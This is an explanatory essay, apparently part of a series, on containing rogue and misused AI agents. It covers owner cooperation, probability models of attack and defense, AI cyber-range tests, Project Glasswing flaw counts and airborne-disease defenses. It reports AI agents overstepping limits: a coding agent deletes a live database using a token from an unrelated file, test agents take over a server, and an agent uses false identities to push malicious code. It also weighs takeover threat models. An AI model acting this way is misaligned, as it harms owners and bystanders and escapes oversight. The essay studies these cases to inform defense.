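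Governments already face pressure to name a culprit. AND Magazine's *Part 2: The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that in November 2026, after outages in the United States that included a halt to flights, Washington insisted that no foreign government was responsible, and Senator Jack Reed called for an independent investigation. The official denial did not settle the matter, though the outages may have had nothing to do with AI agents.

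### Owners who want to help

A rogue agent often harms its own owner. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, uses the case to argue that blaming the agent hides the question of who gave it the power to do this. For containment, it matters more that PocketOS had every reason to stop the agent and could have done so immediately if it had been watching.

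Owners can be slow to tell anyone else. In Manifold's 59 incidents, the median time from the agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days, though some companies may have warned the victims privately much sooner, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and only 12 percent gave the exact model and version. Other companies using the same model need that information to know whether their agents might do the same.

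The threat of punishment can influence the owners of AI agents, but not the agents themselves. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, which Brinsa takes to mean that the people who gave an agent its instructions and authority will be held responsible. This should make companies more careful about what their agents can access. It could also make them slower to admit that an agent has escaped their control, unless regulators are more lenient with those who report early.

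### An agent released on purpose

Somebody may also start an agent and deliberately give up control of it. The instructions that Symantec captured come fairly close to this, with a "Skynet" mode, named after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, that tells the model to keep finding and infecting targets without permission. The operators still had a reason to stay in contact with the agent because they wanted the proceeds of the mining, but somebody who wanted only destruction would have no such reason.

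Arresting such a person might not stop the agent. Some of the Chinese-speaking group's tools kept collecting information and searching for software flaws while their owners were away. They would presumably have continued if the owners had been in jail, until somebody shut down the machines or stopped paying for them. Police would still want to catch the person, who could otherwise launch another agent and may know where the first one is running and which accounts it uses. Defenders would also have to remove the agent the way they would remove one that had no owner.

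This is the hardest combination in the table because the agent can't be frightened and its owner won't help. RAND's participants wanted a way to tell accidents from deliberate attacks, to help them choose a response. An owner who falsely claimed an accident would make the two harder to tell apart. That excuse would help the owner less if the law held owners responsible either way, but someone who has released an agent to cause a catastrophe is unlikely to worry about a fine.

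### An owner who sees no problem

An honest owner might also refuse to stop an agent because it seems harmless. otto.barten and Martin think the law would treat this case much like one where the owner wants a takeover, and that defenders' options would vary by country. If an agent could gain power legally, nobody would be entitled to stop it.

This kind of misjudgment has already happened inside a company. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test whose agents had taken over one of the company's servers, even though they had access to the agents' records. An outsider trying to convince an owner would usually have much less evidence.

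The owner's consent matters less when the agent depends on other companies. If they are convinced they should act, the provider of a hosted model can close the account under its terms of service, and a cloud company or bank can do the same with the accounts it provides, even if the owner objects. An owner who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has much more control. Outsiders can then block only the agent's access to other systems, unless a court or the police step in.

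There are good reasons not to make it too easy to override an owner. Stojan (2026) reports in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* that Arkose Labs, a company that sells protection against bots, classified 77.4 percent of the AI agent sessions it studied as legitimate. Of the legitimate sessions, 97.7 percent carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. These are the vendor's own classifications, but if they are roughly right, a defender that blocked every agent it couldn't identify would mostly block honest ones.

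### Defenses that work against both

Measures that protect a target carry over best between misused and rogue AI, because they don't depend on who is attacking. Anthropic found that none of the cyberattacks in its 2026 report relied on an entirely new kind of technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, exposed services and unpatched equipment, much as the agents did at Hugging Face. Fixing those weaknesses helps against both criminals and rogue agents, as do backups and the other measures on RAND's no-regret list.

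Revoking credentials also works against both people and agents, but how long it works depends on the attacker's persistence. The agents at Hugging Face mostly gave up when their access ended. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. A rogue agent might be just as persistent if its goal depended on regaining access.

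The prospect of prison deters only people. Calls from cooperative owners come mostly when an agent has gone rogue, so a company shouldn't expect one when the attacker is a criminal. Monitoring customers' accounts catches misuse such as GTG-1002's well, but the best-documented rogue agents began in tests, which had no outside customers to monitor. Developers have to monitor their own tests as well, and the US guidance on control incidents is aimed mainly at them.

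A defender can sometimes stop an attack without knowing whether it comes from a person misusing AI or an agent acting on its own. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test in which agents had internet access and some safeguards were switched off. Agents took unauthorized actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer to accept the change, according to Eurasia Review. The maintainer refused, which would have stopped a human criminal just as well. The refusal protected that project, but only the people running the test could switch off the agent.

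## The arithmetic of one attacker against many defenders

The volunteer maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code protected one project, but the agent, or a thousand copies of it, could go on to others. Many people conclude that defenders must eventually lose, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) both apply this saying to attackers who use AI.

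*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. The first list includes "Attackers only need one success", and the second includes "Attackers must penetrate all defenses". Both are true, and simple probability shows when each one matters.

### Many tries and many steps

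Suppose each try at an attack succeeds with probability e, and the tries are independent, so one failure doesn't change the next try's chance of success. All N tries fail with probability (1 − e)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)^N. If e is 0.001, that chance is about 63 percent for 1,000 tries and over 99 percent for 5,000. To keep the risk from 1,000 tries to 5 percent, defenders would have to cut the success rate of each try to about one in 20,000.

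Attackers therefore benefit greatly when each attempt takes few resources. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, defenders have relied for years on the scarcity of skilled hackers, who found it worthwhile to tailor attacks only to valuable targets. AI agents remove that limit.

But attempts are often not independent. If a target's defenses stop one copy of a computer worm, they will usually stop the other million, so the million copies count as roughly one attempt. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that the attempts in a large automated attack on a given target today typically all fail or all succeed. AI could change this by making each attempt different.

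A similar calculation favors the defender when an attack takes many steps, because the defender needs to notice only one of them. If an attack takes k steps and each independently goes unseen with probability q, the chance that they all go unseen is q^k. That is about 35 percent for 10 steps with q = 0.9, and about 37 percent for 100 steps with q = 0.99. So a defender who notices only one step in a hundred will still catch most hundred-step attacks.

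"Unseen" has to mean that nobody acts in time. By this standard, the July break-in at Hugging Face went unseen at first, even though an AI system had flagged it. A company that records everything but reads little of it may have a q close to 1.

The two calculations are linked because e depends on the number of steps in an attack. If each step has a 50 percent chance of going unseen, a ten-step attack succeeds about once in a thousand tries, which is the e in the example above. If defenders force the attacker to take ten more such steps, the success rate falls to about one in a million, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries falls from about 63 percent to 0.1 percent.

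Lohn calculates the chance of a breach as 1 − (1 − p^n)^N, where N is the number of attackers, n is the number of defenses, and p is the chance that each defense fails. With five attackers and ten rather weak defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time, the chance of a breach is about 0.001. By the same formula, 25 such defenses would keep the risk that low against a million independent attackers. Each added defense multiplies the number of attackers needed for the same chance of a breach, so attackers have to increase their numbers much faster than defenders add layers.

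This also works in reverse, and Lohn notes that weakening the defenses has the same effect as an exponential increase in the number of attacks. An AI that made attackers slightly better at getting past every layer could do more harm than one that multiplied the number of attackers by ten.

### One act or a long campaign

The calculation for repeated tries applies to a single irreversible act that takes few visible steps. Stopping other attackers doesn't make up for one who succeeds, so N includes everyone who ever tries, in any country, for as long as the danger lasts. If the chance that someone in the world succeeds is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one success over a century is about 63 percent.

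The detection calculation fits a long campaign, such as espionage or an agent's attempt to gather money and computing power while staying hidden. After breaking in, the attacker has to remain unnoticed for months, and defenders who notice it in the fifth month can still throw it out. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign because it went on for so long.

An attack that takes many steps doesn't always favor defenders. An agent that logs in with a valid password and does only what a regular customer might do could have a 99.9 percent chance of going unnoticed at each step. It would then have about a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 steps unnoticed.

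Many of the worst threats combine a campaign with an irreversible act. A terrorist who wants to release a pathogen needs months of preparation, and any step could give the plan away. Defenders should concentrate on the preparation, and the danger is greatest if AI removes steps from it or lets people do them in private. The single domain theorem leaves out how many visible steps an attacker needs in each domain.

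A short time limit favors the side that needs fewer steps. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents against each other in 15-minute contests where each side attacked the other's machines while keeping its own services running. Attacks with several stages often didn't finish in time, while defending agents were often quicker to find and block the inputs that attackers could exploit. When the defenders also had to keep their services available, the two sides came out nearly equal. This is good evidence that attackers don't automatically win, but most real attackers have more than 15 minutes and can wait until nobody is monitoring the system, such as on a weekend.

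### Attackers that learn

In the calculations so far, every attacker starts from scratch. Lohn also models attackers who learn, so that once they have worked out how to beat a defense, they can beat it every time. Every defense then eventually fails, and its purpose is to make the attacker try often enough for someone to notice.

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses. Each defense takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5 percent chance of detecting each attempt. A detected attacker loses all its progress, because the defender repairs whatever the attacker broke. An attacker therefore needs nearly 300 undetected attempts in a row, and the chance that even one of the 100,000 manages this is under 5 percent.

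The risk depends much more on the number of defenses and the detection rate than on the number of attackers. Doubling the defenses lowers it to about two in a hundred million, while doubling the attackers raises it only to about 9 percent. If the chance of detecting each attempt is 2.5 percent instead of 5, about 70 of the 100,000 attackers get through. Whether the 15 defenses are adequate therefore depends on a detection rate that few companies could estimate to within a factor of two.

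Lohn's model leaves out some things that would help attackers and others that would help defenders. Its attackers never share what they learn, although sharing was most of what the agents at Hugging Face did. In reality, changing a password after catching one attacker would also hinder others who had found it, but in the model it doesn't. The model also assumes that the 15 defenses fail independently, and they would protect much less if they shared a flaw.

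### Copying the rival's strategy

These calculations don't depend on which side has more resources, but diffusion plans rely on defenders having more people, money and computing power. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the most careful version of that idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them similar influence.

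The name comes from a proof about games like tic-tac-toe, where an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy. The proof works because both players have the same moves available.

Suppose a rogue AI controls 1 percent of the world's computing power and has found an excellent way to turn it into more. If the assumption holds, the people who control the other 99 percent can have their own AI do the same thing, and will keep about 99 percent of the influence. They need aligned AI that plans about as well as the rogue AI, though it doesn't have to predict the rogue AI's plan, so the assumption already requires a good deal of success in alignment.

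Christiano assumes this for the sake of argument and describes several ways it could fail. For example, people who care less about the distant future than other actors will end up with less influence over it. Christiano thinks this may give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the overall picture. In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on AI alignment, called this "too glib" because even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. Christiano added there that the assumption could also fail because people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI when it seemed like a good idea at the time.

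Dai's main objection applies to defender systems. An AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, and one common mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An unaligned AI isn't limited in this way. Christiano replied that the user's relevant wish is something like gaining influence and staying in control of it, rather than a detailed instruction like "Start a car company", so the AI is free to choose good means. Dai suspected him of describing the user's wishes narrowly when arguing that such an AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it would be competitive.

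The dispute is hard to settle in general. A defender that has to explain every action before taking it will be at a disadvantage against a fast attacker. The assumption is more plausible for a defender allowed to do whatever works, but that defender is much more like the powerful guards that worried Russell.

The assumption also has a more basic limit as an argument that containment works, because it concerns keeping a share of influence rather than preventing harm. If someone with 1 percent of the world's resources burns down a library, the people with the other 99 percent could burn down 99 libraries, but this wouldn't bring the first one back. Copying a rival's strategy works when the rival wants to accumulate something, but it does nothing against someone who releases a pathogen and doesn't care what happens next.

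A more capable model may not help the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable model for predicting protein structures, which may not easily find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker model. It adds that any advantage from having the better model shrinks as a field approaches a ceiling on performance. The outcome then depends on whether the technology favors attack or defense.

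### When both sides invest more

AI will probably make both attackers and defenders more productive. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in some kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides favors attackers at first and defenders later.

One of their examples is the search for "zero days", software flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defenders find D. The defenders have missed a fraction (N − D)/N of the flaws, so the attacker can expect to have found A × (N − D)/N zero days. The table shows the result when N is 10 and both sides put in the same effort.

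| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Flaws that only the attacker finds, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so nearly everything the attacker finds is useful. More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws. After that, the defenders have already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a similar pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in a border that an attacker can concentrate on, and a large enough army leaves none.

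The model supports the hope that AI tools will eventually make software much safer, but it doesn't show where we are on the curve today. Even near the safe end, a large program can have many flaws left. If it has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 99 percent of them, the attacker will have found about 99 that the defenders missed, and may need only one of them.

The simple model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe say defenders would have a decisive advantage if their tools found a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They also think AI tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would favor defenders, since the attacker can't use a flaw that defenders also find.

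More investment favors defense only if the defenders invest. In the table's example, an attacker who finds five flaws while the defenders look for none can use all five. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. It applies even when the software's maker has done everything right, because a hospital that never installs the fixes is still vulnerable.

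Some conflicts never reach the stage that favors defenders. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, so 10 missiles cause 2.5 hits and 100 missiles cause 25, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fill the sky with enough of them to block every path, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defenders benefit from scale when they can cover every route of attack and full coverage of a route stops nearly everything on it. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest studying pathogen attacks but don't analyze them, so their paper gives little support to either side's claims about this domain, which matters most to the nonproliferation argument.

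### When the attacker responds

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, each side puts in its effort once and never adjusts. In a newer model, from Bono's *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the attacker uses AI both to attack more strongly and to wear down the particular defenses it faces. In an invented example, an attack without AI has odds of 1 to 9 and succeeds 10 percent of the time. The defender's AI improves the defender's odds tenfold, so the attack's odds fall to 1 to 90, or about 1 percent. If the attacker's own AI doubles the strength of the attack, the odds become 2 to 90, or about 2 percent. If it also learns to evade the defender's AI, so that the tenfold improvement shrinks to fourfold, the odds become 2 to 36, or about 5 percent.

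The defender is still better off than without AI, but it has lost much of the benefit. Its investment also gives the attacker a reason to invest more, at least up to a point, because there is more defense to wear down. In Bono's model, the contest reaches a stable balance under fairly mild conditions, but that balance may be expensive.

Bono then considers a defender with many places to protect. If what the defender learns in one place doesn't help in the others, its effort spreads thinner as the number of places grows, until each is hardly better protected than if the defender had no AI. If what it learns in one place helps fully in all the others, the number of places stops mattering. This is a serious answer to the claim that defenders must lose because they have more to protect. It also fits the GTG-1002 case, since Anthropic could see a pattern that no single target could.

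Bono argues, though, that defenders will share too little, because each company bears the burden of sharing while others get most of the benefit. A company's own defenses may also just push the attacker toward a neighbor, so companies spend too much on them relative to sharing. Bono doesn't prove this part formally, but it matches a familiar complaint about computer security. Sharing also doesn't stop an attacker from getting in through a supplier's software, although it can help defenders notice what the attacker does next.

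### Time to attack, time to defend

Even a perfect defense is useless if it arrives late. In a draft paper on what they call the "polarity problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the future will have one dominant superintelligent AI or several. Their answer depends on whether the first very capable AI can disable the second before the second has built a defense.

The model uses three quantities: the time to plan and carry out an attack, the time to build a defense, and the lag between the first AI's start and the second's. Each AI also needs time to develop before it can do either, and this time is assumed to be the same for both. Suppose development takes 40 days, an attack 30, and a defense 20, and the second AI starts 15 days late. The first AI can attack on day 70, after 40 + 30 days. The second has its defense ready on day 75, after 15 + 40 + 20 days. The attack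 succeeds, even though a defense takes less time to build than an attack. If the lag were 5 days, the defense would be ready on day 65 and the attack would fail.

In general, the attack succeeds if development time plus attack time is less than lag plus development time plus defense time. Development time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the condition is:

attack time < lag + defense time

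If development took 400 days in the example, the attack would come on day 430 and the defense would still be five days late. If the lag alone is longer than the attack time, the attack succeeds no matter how quickly the defender works.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting the AIs' resources to slow both attack and defense. In their example, an attack takes 100 days, while a defense takes 50 days plus a lag of 51, so the attacker wins by a day. If scarce resources make attack and defense each take 50% longer, the attacker needs 150 days and the defender 126, including the lag, so the defender wins. Slowing both sides helps the defender because the lag stays the same. If faster AI instead halved both times in the original example, the attacker would win, needing 50 days to the defender's 76.

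This very simple model assumes that attacks either succeed or fail completely, a finished defense works forever, there is only one round, and the AIs can't bargain. The basic version has only two AIs. With more, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect fewer attacks, because an attacker would have to beat every rival in time and might not know whether it was first.

They think a world with many AIs is probably safer for people. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, a single winner is probably unaligned, while a large population would include some aligned AIs. They acknowledge that people could still be casualties of a war between AIs. Having many AIs is safer if the danger is that one takes control, but possibly not if any one of them could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Among 100 AIs, about 90 would be unaligned, and the calculation for repeated tries would apply to all 90.

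In the model, the attacker has the head start. Diffusion plans that rely on staged release are meant to give it to the defenders instead, a case Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work out. An AI that is behind can successfully attack the leader only if attack time plus lag is less than defense time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think the model fits conflicts between AIs and humans, so applying it to people with AI tools is a stretch, but the comparison is useful for deciding who benefits from a head start.

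Suppose defenders get a new model 15 days before attackers do, and attackers then need 30 days to turn it into an attack. Defenders have 45 days to protect themselves. A browser maker that can fix flaws and update its users in 10 days would be safe without any head start. A power company that needs 400 days to replace old equipment would need a head start of more than a year, so it would gain far more from speeding up its repairs than from getting the model a few weeks early.

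## Attack and defense in computer networks, biology and persuasion

A browser maker that can update its users in ten days has very different prospects for defending computers than a power company that needs 400. Biology and persuasion are harder still to compare with either, because no automatic update can protect people from disease or persuasion. Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* makes the unusual argument that defenders could keep up with attackers in all three domains, and explains how. His claims about computer networks are the easiest to check, since companies and governments published a good deal of data in 2026. There is much less data on biology, the domain that matters most to the nonproliferation argument, and very little on protecting people from persuasion.

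### Finding the bugs before release

Buterin expects software security to strongly favor defenders in the long run. Once developers routinely check their code with good bug-finding AI, he argues, an attacker who runs the same AI on the finished program will find little left to exploit. Many security professionals are more pessimistic and think that truly secure software is unachievable, so the best anyone can do is fix bugs as they turn up.

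He doesn't expect all bugs to disappear. Some come from misjudging what people want a program to do, and companies will often use AI to write more code instead of safer code. But he thinks neither problem matters much to whether an attacker can take control of "the thing keeping us alive".

Buterin's direct evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but it is weak because he took it from a survey written by an AI research tool. His argument specifically against *AI 2027* is better. The scenario imagines 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI, and if they couldn't write code without such bugs, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This argument doesn't show that today's software is secure, and Buterin accepts that an attacker with the only good bug finder would find plenty of bugs in the short term.

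Developers can also protect a program against undiscovered bugs by reducing the code that strangers can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic had Claude look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). One was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant computers. People who hadn't logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. After a fix in version 10.6, about a fifth of the program's code was out of their reach, so intruders without an account can't exploit any bugs in it.

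The pessimistic argument depends on patch lag, the delay in repairing known flaws that worries Hendrycks and colleagues. If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, attackers have more flaws to exploit until the backlog is cleared. Buterin's mechanism applies to new software with an active developer, but much of the software that hospitals and power companies run is old and not actively developed.

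### What defenders found, and what they fixed

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which Nouri cites as a precedent, competing AI systems had to find and repair flaws that DARPA had planted in widely used open-source programs, without human help. According to DARPA, the systems in the August 2025 final found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Also in 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for flaws, found one in SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones. Google said attackers already knew about the flaw and that the discovery stopped them from exploiting it.

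Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking to release publicly. In the first month or so, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. By October, the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and it doesn't show how many flaws they fixed.

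Repairs are easier to follow in open-source software, where Anthropic reports flaws to each program's maintainers, who are often unpaid. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on November 2.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
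| Anthropic or the firms reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The stages overlap because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at their request. Still, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had already said in May that finding flaws no longer limited progress. Checking, reporting and fixing them took much longer, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

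Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Claude also tends to exaggerate how serious flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

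Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck argued in November that the fixes had stalled. Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each flaw the company has reported or plans to report, showed 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. But the count on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over the same period, so maintainers may have been fixing flaws steadily while the ledger lagged behind. Outsiders can't easily check the dashboard's figure. The security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint in June, objecting in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic wouldn't release details and expected people to trust it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither count includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own software, so both understate the total.

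The result of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model depends on how many of the flaws they find defenders fix. In their example, a program has 10 flaws and each side finds 8. If the defender fixes all 8, the attacker is left with 1.6 usable flaws on average. If the defender fixes only one, the attacker can expect to have 7.2, and better bug finders would help the attacker much more than the defender. The share of found flaws that get fixed should rise above one in eight as maintainers work through recent reports, and Firefox is already close to fixing all of them. But Firefox has paid staff and automatic updates, and many open-source projects have neither.

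### What attackers did to a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack by having them break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, The Decoder reported. That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones.

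AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The goal is to obtain the administrator's password data for the research part of the network. AISI spent five months on the range and deliberately planted no way in, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected no public model to solve the range in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

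GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and used $168 worth of computing. At that price, an attacker could try to attack a hundred companies for less than $17,000. But AISI tested the model with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking turned off, and customers can't buy that version.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the range was also easier to attack than a real company. It had software that automatically blocks some attacks on individual computers, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the intrusion. AISI had switched off one of Windows' password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent fixes. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without any passwords. The network was small and had no cloud services or real employees.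 However, AISI thought the models could probably do more than it had seen, and called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought the newest models could probably break into some British organizations unaided. He also thought such attacks would be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody reacts in time. He therefore told organizations to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours and to take old systems offline if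 they can't be maintained. The furniture supplier could perhaps do this, but a hospital that depends on an old scanner may not be able to.

### Why the two records don't settle who is ahead

The 629 fixes and Firefox's 271 can't be compared directly with AISI's 23 successful attacks. Glasswing counts flaws in individual programs, while AISI counts complete break-ins to one network, where an attacker may combine several weaknesses, including badly chosen settings that no software update would fix. Maintainers could repair thousands of flaws without closing any of the routes that the models used in Zero Energy.

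Each record also leaves out the opponent. Nobody in Glasswing tries to exploit the remaining flaws, and one of them might be enough for an attack to succeed. Zero Energy has no defenders responding to the attack, which a single alert to the right person might have ended. The conditions also favor the side being measured, because defenders in Glasswing have the source code and the owner's cooperation, and the attackers in Zero Energy had unrestricted models.

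A fair test would start with two copies of the same network. A defender AI would get a fixed budget to strengthen one copy and respond to intruders there, and the same attacking model would then try to break into both. The difference in success rates would show how much the defender had helped. The 15-minute contests in *Cybersecurity AI* come closer to this than Glasswing or Zero Energy, because both sides take part, but they are too short to be good evidence about a real company. AISI said in April that it intended to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Results from those ranges would be much better evidence about containment than Zero Energy is.

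For now, the evidence fits each side's description of a different part of the domain. Software with a well-funded owner and automatic updates is probably getting safer, while organizations that can't install fixes quickly or notice intruders are probably in more danger than they were a year ago. Buterin may be right about the eventual outcome, but most of the damage could happen before then.

### An 18-fold cut in transmission

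Buterin wants to make it hard for any airborne disease to spread, which doesn't require identifying the attacker or finding a cure. He suggests that cleaner air, through filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, might reduce transmission 4-fold. Instant tests that let infected people know to quarantine might reduce it a further 3-fold, and even crude ways of strengthening the immune defenses of the nose and lungs might add 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, and he gives a range of perhaps 10 to 20. He claims this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, "even measles".

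Measles is a good test because it is among the most contagious diseases known. In a population without immunity, one case infects roughly 12 to 18 other people. An outbreak grows if each case infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks if each infects fewer.

| Cut in transmission | New infections per case, if measles starts at 12 | New infections per case, if measles starts at 18 |
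|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 18-fold | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The claim about measles holds at the top of Buterin's range but not at the bottom. With an 18-fold cut, each case of the most contagious strain would infect about one other person, which is the threshold for spread. With a 10-fold cut, measles would still spread in a population without immunity, though many places would do better because most people there are vaccinated. An engineered virus would be worse in this respect because nobody would be immune to it.

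The multiplication also assumes that the measures reach everyone and don't overlap. Suppose they cut transmission 18-fold in 90 percent of the situations where a disease spreads and do nothing in the other 10 percent, such as homes without filters. Transmission would fall to 0.1 + 0.9/18 = 0.15 of its original level, a reduction of less than 7-fold. A disease that starts at 15 new infections per case would still produce 2.25 and keep spreading, while one that starts at 3 would fall to 0.45 and die out. The last few unprotected places therefore matter much more for very contagious diseases.

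The 3-fold cut from testing is the most fragile of the three. Someone designing a weapon would try to make it hard to detect, and the virus in *AI 2027* spreads silently before killing anyone. If people don't know they are infected, they won't quarantine, and the other two measures together give only a 6-fold cut. Buterin proposes monitoring the environment for new viral sequences. He notes that familiar PCR tests can't do this because they look for known sequences. Such monitoring would probably have to be widespread to give enough warning.

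But measures that don't stop the disease completely can still save many lives. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and each case infects 15 others, the fifth round of infection would produce about 76 million new cases. At 1.5 per case, it would produce about 760. That would give scientists far more time to make a vaccine, so Buterin's case is stronger if his measures only need to gain time than if they have to end the outbreak by themselves.

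Buterin's factors are rough guesses, and he cites no trial of the measures in combination. He adds that they are far from the theoretical best. His estimate excludes mirror life and mosquito-sized killer drones. A commenter called Viliam, responding to Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), guessed that less than 1 percent of people would have prepared by the time of an attack. Viliam also suggested that a superintelligent AI could make preparation unfashionable, design a virus that passes through common filters, and attack in several ways at once.

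These measures would protect more than a small community of hobbyists only if they also met Buterin's three conditions for defense against a hostile leading AI: independent security forces, defenses that the AI can't hack all at once, and a public that still wants to resist. Biological defense would then depend on successful defense against hacking and persuasion, because air filters wouldn't protect people if they were hacked or if the public stopped believing in them.

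### Whether AI helps a beginner make a virus

The diffusion side replies that a biological attacker needs practical skill as well as information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested something close to this. In the trial, 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the internet group.

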